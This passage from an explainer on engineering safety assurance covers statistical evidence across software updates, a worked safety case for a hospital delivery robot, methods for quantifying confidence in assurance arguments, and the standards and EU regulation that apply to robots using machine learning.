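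### After an update

All of these calculations assume one system under unchanging conditions, but Waymo's record combines many software releases. Waymo gives three reasons for combining them. First, its fleet has grown so fast that recent miles make up most of the total. Second, dividing the miles by release would leave too few for firm conclusions about each release. Third, researchers who study older safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, combine products from several manufacturers.

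These are good reasons if the question is what the technology has done for road safety so far. Waymo leaves the separate question of whether today's release is safe to the checks it makes before each release. A bad release can barely show in a combined record. If Waymo drove 250 million miles at its present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and a new release then doubled that rate, the combined rate would rise only to 0.72 after another 20 million miles.

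Looking at the new release separately would probably expose the problem, because those 20 million miles would include about 27 injury crashes instead of 13. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet is adding about 50 million a quarter and covers 20 million in about five weeks. The same check is impractical for serious crashes, which occur at a rate of three in 271 million miles. Reliably detecting a doubling of that rate would take roughly 900 million miles, or four and a half years, and Waymo would issue many more releases in that time.

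Littlewood and Strigini are strict about updates because a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much harm that fault may do. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair by observation is to run the new version for a long time. They note that in some large systems with a long history of repairs, the next repair was as likely to make the software worse as better.

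They do accept that trust can carry over between versions when each version changes little and engineers understand how the parts interact. This could apply to a corrected line in a control program, but it is a poor fit for retraining a neural network, which may alter every weight and change how the robot behaves in situations unrelated to the new data.

Between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it there is a middle course, since

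P(new version meets the limit) ≥ P(old version met it) − P(new version is worse)

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in the old version, and none of ten earlier updates made the robot worse. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, that the next update will, so she can be at least 87% confident in the new version. A second update without fresh evidence would lower this to 78%. Zhao and colleagues develop this idea by extending conservative Bayesian inference to partial beliefs about the old and new failure rates together. The method also applies when the same vehicle moves to a new city.

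Some developers instead cite steady improvement from version to version as evidence of safety. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) studied 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, when a human test driver took over. They found that models of the trend could help a company plan its testing. In the later paper, Zhao and colleagues argue against using such a trend directly as evidence of safety. Take-overs are not accidents, and their number may fall because drivers have come to trust the car.

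The best argument that evidence remains valid after retraining is that other parts of the system stay the same. If a simple, unchanged safety subsystem prevents most accidents, the overall accident rate may depend little on which network is driving. Zhao and colleagues use this argument to justify a constant failure rate as a first approximation, but they add that retraining the network changes which failures the subsystem has to catch. For example, a speed limiter with a range sensor at knee height may have an excellent record with a network that typically erred by approaching people too fast. If the retrained network typically errs by swinging the arm at head height, that record is no longer evidence that the robot is safe.

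## Combining the evidence in a safety case

Using an old record as evidence after retraining requires an argument about what has stayed the same. A safety case sets out such arguments in full, including the claims about a system's safety, the evidence for them, and why the evidence supports them.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces safety cases to British workplace regulation. In the 1970s, a committee on safety at work observed that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date soon after they took effect, if not before. Britain then began requiring operators to assess their own risks and justify their precautions. The practice later spread to offshore oil, railways, defence and cars.

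### A safety case for the braking robot

The delivery robot drives at up to 1.5 m/s and must come to rest within 0.75 m when an obstacle appears. A short safety case for it could look like this:

1. The main claim is that the robot overruns 0.75 m in fewer than 1% of its stops on the hospital's floors.
2. The argument is that the robot can overrun only if its speed, its reaction time or its braking is outside a limit, so it is enough to show that this rarely happens.
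3. The first supporting claim is that the robot stops in time if it drives at 1.5 m/s or less, reacts within 0.1 s and brakes at 1.875 m/s² or more. The evidence is the proof.
4. The second supporting claim is that all three limits hold in more than 99% of stops. The evidence is a record of 300 independent stops on randomly chosen floors, with no violation.
5. Two side claims justify the use of this evidence. One is that the program that checked the proof is sound, and the other is that the 300 floors represent the ones where the robot will work.

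For 300 stops without an overrun, the zero-failure bound is 0.99%, so the case supports an overrun rate below 1% per stop with 95% confidence. It does not support a rate of zero, because a robot that overruns on average once in 200 stops would still have a 22% chance of completing 300 without an overrun. If the hospital's robots together make 200 stops a day, a rate just under 1% would mean about two overruns a day.

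Counting overruns in the same 300 stops would have given the same 1% bound without the proof. But with the proof, engineers know which three quantities to measure, and they can measure braking without putting anyone in front of the robot. If the company retrains the network, engineers have to repeat the proof and measure the reaction time again, but they can reuse the records of how well the brakes grip the floors.

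### Adding up doubts

Suppose that three teams test the robot separately, one measuring braking, one reaction time and one speed. Each team completes 300 trials without a violation and reports a violation rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Each team's procedure has at most a 5% chance of producing a false bound, so the chance that at least one of the three bounds is false is at most

5% + 5% + 5% = 15%

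All three statements therefore hold together with at least 85% confidence, however their errors are related. The joint confidence is 0.95³, or 85.7%, if the errors are independent, and 95% if they always occur together.

The violation rates add up too. If each of the three limits is violated in up to 1% of stops, and no stop violates two, the robot may overrun in up to 3%. The three separate tests, with 900 trials in total, thus support a rate below 3% with 85% confidence. The 300 stops that recorded all three quantities supported a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. To match that with separate tests, each team would need 1,227 trials without a violation. Engineers who can run the complete robot should therefore record all three quantities in the same trials.

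By this arithmetic, a safety case that combines ten statements, each with 95% confidence, guarantees only 50% confidence that all ten hold. With twenty such statements, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero.

### Doubts the 95% leaves out

The 95% allows for bad luck in the choice of trials and nothing else. Residual uncertainty also enters in at least five other ways.

| Source of doubt | Example for the braking robot | A way to reduce it |
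|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | The rule ignores people who walk towards the robot | Watch how people move around it |
| False assumption | The brakes weaken when the robot carries a heavy load | Measure braking at full load |
| Unsound tool | The verifier accepts a false proof, or a logger rounds reaction times down | Check the result with a different tool |
| Unrepresentative data | All 300 stops took place in a dry week | Choose times at random as well as floors |
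| Changed conditions | The hospital buys a new floor polish | Repeat the brake trials |

The specification is particularly easy to get wrong because engineers tend to think of braking as the safe choice. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that a car's automatic emergency brake can cause severe harm if it brakes at the wrong moment. A delivery robot that stops for a shadow may be hit by the hospital bed behind it, and the 0.75 m rule does not forbid such a stop. Rueß and Burton call this difference between the intended and specified function a semantic gap, and they think it undermines confidence that a safety case reflects the safety actually achieved.

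Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for including such doubts in the estimated risk:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is the confidence that the safety case is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is correct, and R₂ is the risk if it is not. Suppose P is 95%, R₁ is one overrun in 100 stops, and R₂ is one in 10. The overall risk is then 1.45%, which is not much worse than 1%.

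Doubt about the argument matters far more when failures are rare. If a company claims one failure in a million, is 99% sure of its argument, and would expect one failure in 100 if the argument were wrong, the overall risk is about one in 10,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. More simulated runs would hardly change this figure unless they also made the argument more credible.

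Nobody can measure P by counting trials, so researchers have proposed various ways to estimate it or do without it.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement and each arrow shows that one statement affects the probability of another. Assessors supply the probabilities, and a program calculates how evidence about one node changes the rest. The method's main advantage is that it can represent shared causes, such as a wet floor, which may weaken the brakes and also produce reflections that interfere with the camera.

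Bloomfield and Rushby give a software testing example whose nodes are whether the specification, the program and the test oracle (the means of deciding that a test has passed) are each correct, and whether the program passes its tests. An incorrect specification makes both the program and the oracle more likely to be wrong. They report a 33% probability that a wrong program would pass. Requiring evidence that the specification is testable, which makes a good oracle more likely, lowers this to 13%.

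The example is useful, but those figures can't be right. In Bloomfield and Rushby's table of probabilities, a wrong program passes 5% of the time if the oracle is correct and 30% if it is not, so the overall probability that a wrong program passes must lie between those values. Their printed inputs give about 14% before the extra requirement and 8% after it. The conclusion that the oracle is the weak point still holds, and they acknowledge that the inputs were "plucked from the air". But if two specialists can publish a result that contradicts their own inputs, an assessor checking hundreds of nodes would have little chance of noticing a similar error.

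### Dempster-Shafer belief functions

With ordinary probabilities, an assessor who is 80% confident in a claim must assign the other 20% to its being false. Dempster-Shafer theory lets her leave some of that 20% uncommitted. For example, she might assign 80% to the claim that the 300 floors represent the hospital, 5% to the claim that they don't, and 15% to "don't know". Her belief in the claim is then 80%, and its plausibility, which is 100% minus her belief that it is false, is 95%.

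Dempster's rule combines the opinions of independent sources. If a second inspector assigns 60% to yes, 10% to no and 30% to "don't know", the calculation is:

1. Multiply every share of the first opinion by every share of the second.
2. Discard the products where one inspector says yes and the other no. Here these are 80% × 10% and 5% × 60%, or 11% in total.
3. Add up the products that support yes, which come to 81%, and divide by the remaining 89%.

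The combined belief is 91% and the plausibility 96%. The second step can give misleading results when sources disagree strongly. Suppose one investigator of a crash assigns 99% to the brakes, another assigns 99% to the software, and each assigns the remaining 1% to the sensor. Because the sensor is the only cause both consider possible, the rule discards the others and assigns 100% belief to the sensor, even though both investigators thought it very unlikely to be at fault.

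Researchers have proposed many alternative rules. Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, write the link between premises and conclusion as a logical formula, use Dempster-Shafer theory to carry uncertainty through it, and convert experts' opinions into the numbers this requires. They also offer a version without numbers. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* acknowledges that the numbers are often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs", which is one reason to want such a version.

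### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to examine the argument first and calculate afterwards, if at all. Their approach appears in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto written partly because ordinary safety cases were struggling with autonomous systems driven by machine learning. It has three stages:

1. Assessors check that the conclusion follows from the supporting claims, and that each piece of evidence supports the claim attached to it.
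2. They look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. They must resolve each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt, and they keep a record of it either way.
3. If numbers would help, they estimate how confident they are in each claim and combine the estimates.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report that the robot overran near the loading bay. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim, such as the discovery that cleaners were on strike during the brake trials.

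Assessors may accept a doubt only if its risk is small, and they must also consider how many such doubts there are. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of warnings from a program that analyses code, some of which people must review by hand. Ten such reviews may be acceptable where a hundred are not, because the reviewer could overlook a fault in each one.

For the third stage, Bloomfield and Rushby used to add up doubts, as in the example of the three teams. They no longer recommend this for general use because it gives such low confidence in long arguments. Their newer method uses a different formula for each way the supporting claims can be related. The table applies five of these formulas to the same three claims, which have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

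| How the three claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their doubts may be related in any way | 100% minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Average | 85% |
| All address the same doubts | Highest confidence | 90% |
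| They address the same claim by different means, with independent doubts | 100% minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The result depends much more on the choice of row than on small changes to the three estimates. The braking case needs both the proof and the trials, because the proof shows what happens if the three limits hold and the trials show how often they hold. A 2% doubt about the proof and a 5% doubt about the trials therefore add up to as much as 7%. Multiplying them, as in the last row, would give 0.1%, which would be wrong even though a proof and a set of trials are different kinds of evidence. Multiplication would be appropriate if a second team had measured the floors with a friction meter, provided that both teams had not relied on the same wrong list of floors.

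### The case against confidence numbers

Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments (journal version, 2017). Six methods used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, five used Bayesian networks, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each method's own worked example, then altered it to see whether the result remained plausible. They found implausible results for nine methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for this test.

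A method for combining evidence by Ayoub, Chang and colleagues can mask bad evidence with good. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and supposed that the evidence about one of them was bad. The calculated belief that the system was safe fell only from 80% to 77%. When they grouped 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the belief fell to 8%. An engineer could therefore raise the confidence in a safety case by dividing its hazards into smaller ones.

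A second method, by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng, gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe, given 85% confidence that engineers had found all its hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, the method still gave 86.4% confidence in safety. A third method included a yes-or-no question about whether records of the staff's competence existed, so a record showing that they were incompetent would count as a yes.

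Graydon and Holloway also found very little evidence that the methods work. One group had tested its method on 31 master's students, but apparently used the same data to tune it. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation, and 13 agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Few papers explained how much confidence was enough to put a system into service. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these methods for that decision until strong, direct evidence shows that the results are trustworthy. They warned that until then, numbers may lead people to trust an assessment too much.

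Several researchers have since proposed improved methods, and Bloomfield and Rushby reply to the counterexamples. They argue that the bad evidence about one hazard would stop an Assurance 2.0 assessment at the first stage, before any calculation. They also multiply by confidence in the side claim, so doubt about the list of hazards lowers overall confidence proportionally. With 90% confidence in the other claims, 85% confidence in the list gives an overall confidence of 76.5%, and 0.1% confidence in the list gives about 0.1%.

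Averaging confidence across claims makes the result depend on how hazards are divided. Claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the first is split into ten claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby dismiss this problem as contrived, arguing that hazards usually divide naturally and that ten smaller pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence than the whole. Their answer depends on the assessor lowering the figures after a split, and a team that wants its product approved has an incentive to leave them unchanged.

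The replies deal with the worst examples, but mostly by having people reject a bad argument before the calculation starts. They do not supply the evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for, such as a study showing that different assessors reach similar figures or that systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. How high a figure must be also remains an open question. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks, notes that practitioners must choose the thresholds themselves.

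Bloomfield and Rushby make the fair point that words can mislead as well as numbers. They cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which American officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways. As an example of misleading numbers, they cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

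*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that marks each claim as true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a numerical confidence. A claim counts as true only if the evidence is consistent and unambiguous and comes from trusted sources and sound methods, or if people can enforce the claim or detect when it stops being true. If a side claim is not true, the claim above it becomes uncertain. In the braking case, doubt about whether the 300 floors are representative would make the main claim uncertain, however good the proof is. The method shows the team where to work next, but not which of several doubts matters most, and its developers have not yet tested it on real cases.

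A sensible compromise is to use numbers where they come from counting and words elsewhere. "Fewer than 1% of stops overrun, with 95% confidence" belongs in the main claim because anyone can repeat the calculation. "We are 93% sure that the floors are representative" is only an opinion, and an assessor would learn more from a description of how the engineers chose the floors. The assessor can still try several values in the formula for overall risk to see which doubts could change the decision.

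### Standards for learned control

The University of York's voluntary AMLAS guidance, published in 2021, explains how to build a safety case for a component that uses machine learning. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. *Verification of the learned model*, from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, calls for evidence about every defined operating scenario and for test data kept separate from the training data. The evidence can come from tests on the real system or in a simulator, or from mathematical analysis.

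UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for autonomous products, mainly vehicles that operate without human supervision. It does not set a minimum number of test miles or an acceptable accident rate, so the developer has to propose and defend both.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers road-vehicle hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but can't see a pedestrian against low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how to argue that an AI component is safe enough. Neither was written for hospital robots, but ISO 21448 addresses the kind of problem that the braking robot has on a wet floor.

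ISO 10218 (2025) covers industrial robots and the workplaces built around them. It concentrates on risk assessment and on safety functions such as protective stops and limits on speed and force. A company can therefore constrain a learned controller with conventional safety functions and base much of its safety case on them. This approach suits a factory arm better than a humanoid that may fall over when it stops.

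None of these documents appears to contain requirements specific to control code written by a language model. An assessor can examine code that engineers freeze before delivery, but not code that the model will write later, while the robot is working.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation, which will apply from 20 January 2027, is the law that bears most directly on robots sold in Europe. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) describes two new categories that always need assessment by an independent body: safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. Such a machine must stay within defined limits however its behaviour changes. A proof that a speed limiter works for every command a network might send would be good evidence that the machine does so.

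Manufacturers dispute what the categories cover. The regulation refers to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Gowling WLG takes this to include any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function. On a more literal reading, a network whose weights stay fixed after delivery does not evolve, and neither does a generated program once engineers have frozen it. A robot that keeps generating new programs might qualify, but only if those programs perform a safety function. Four European industry associations have asked to postpone these provisions, according to IBF Solutions.

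The EU has also removed machinery and its AI safety components from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which lawmakers agreed in May 2026 and which is now in force. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards developed for the AI Act to support a presumption that they comply with the Machinery Regulation (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Where no harmonised standard exists yet, they must still assess the risks using current technical standards.

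Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion article, argues that standards can't replace obligations missing from the law. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake. The driver stops in time, but there is no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

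Such a record would matter even more for a robot that generates its own programs. Unless the robot stores each program with the instruction and sensor data used to generate it, investigators may be unable to find out which program was running when somebody got hurt. The manufacturer also could not use the incident to correct its safety case, because it would not know which claim was false.
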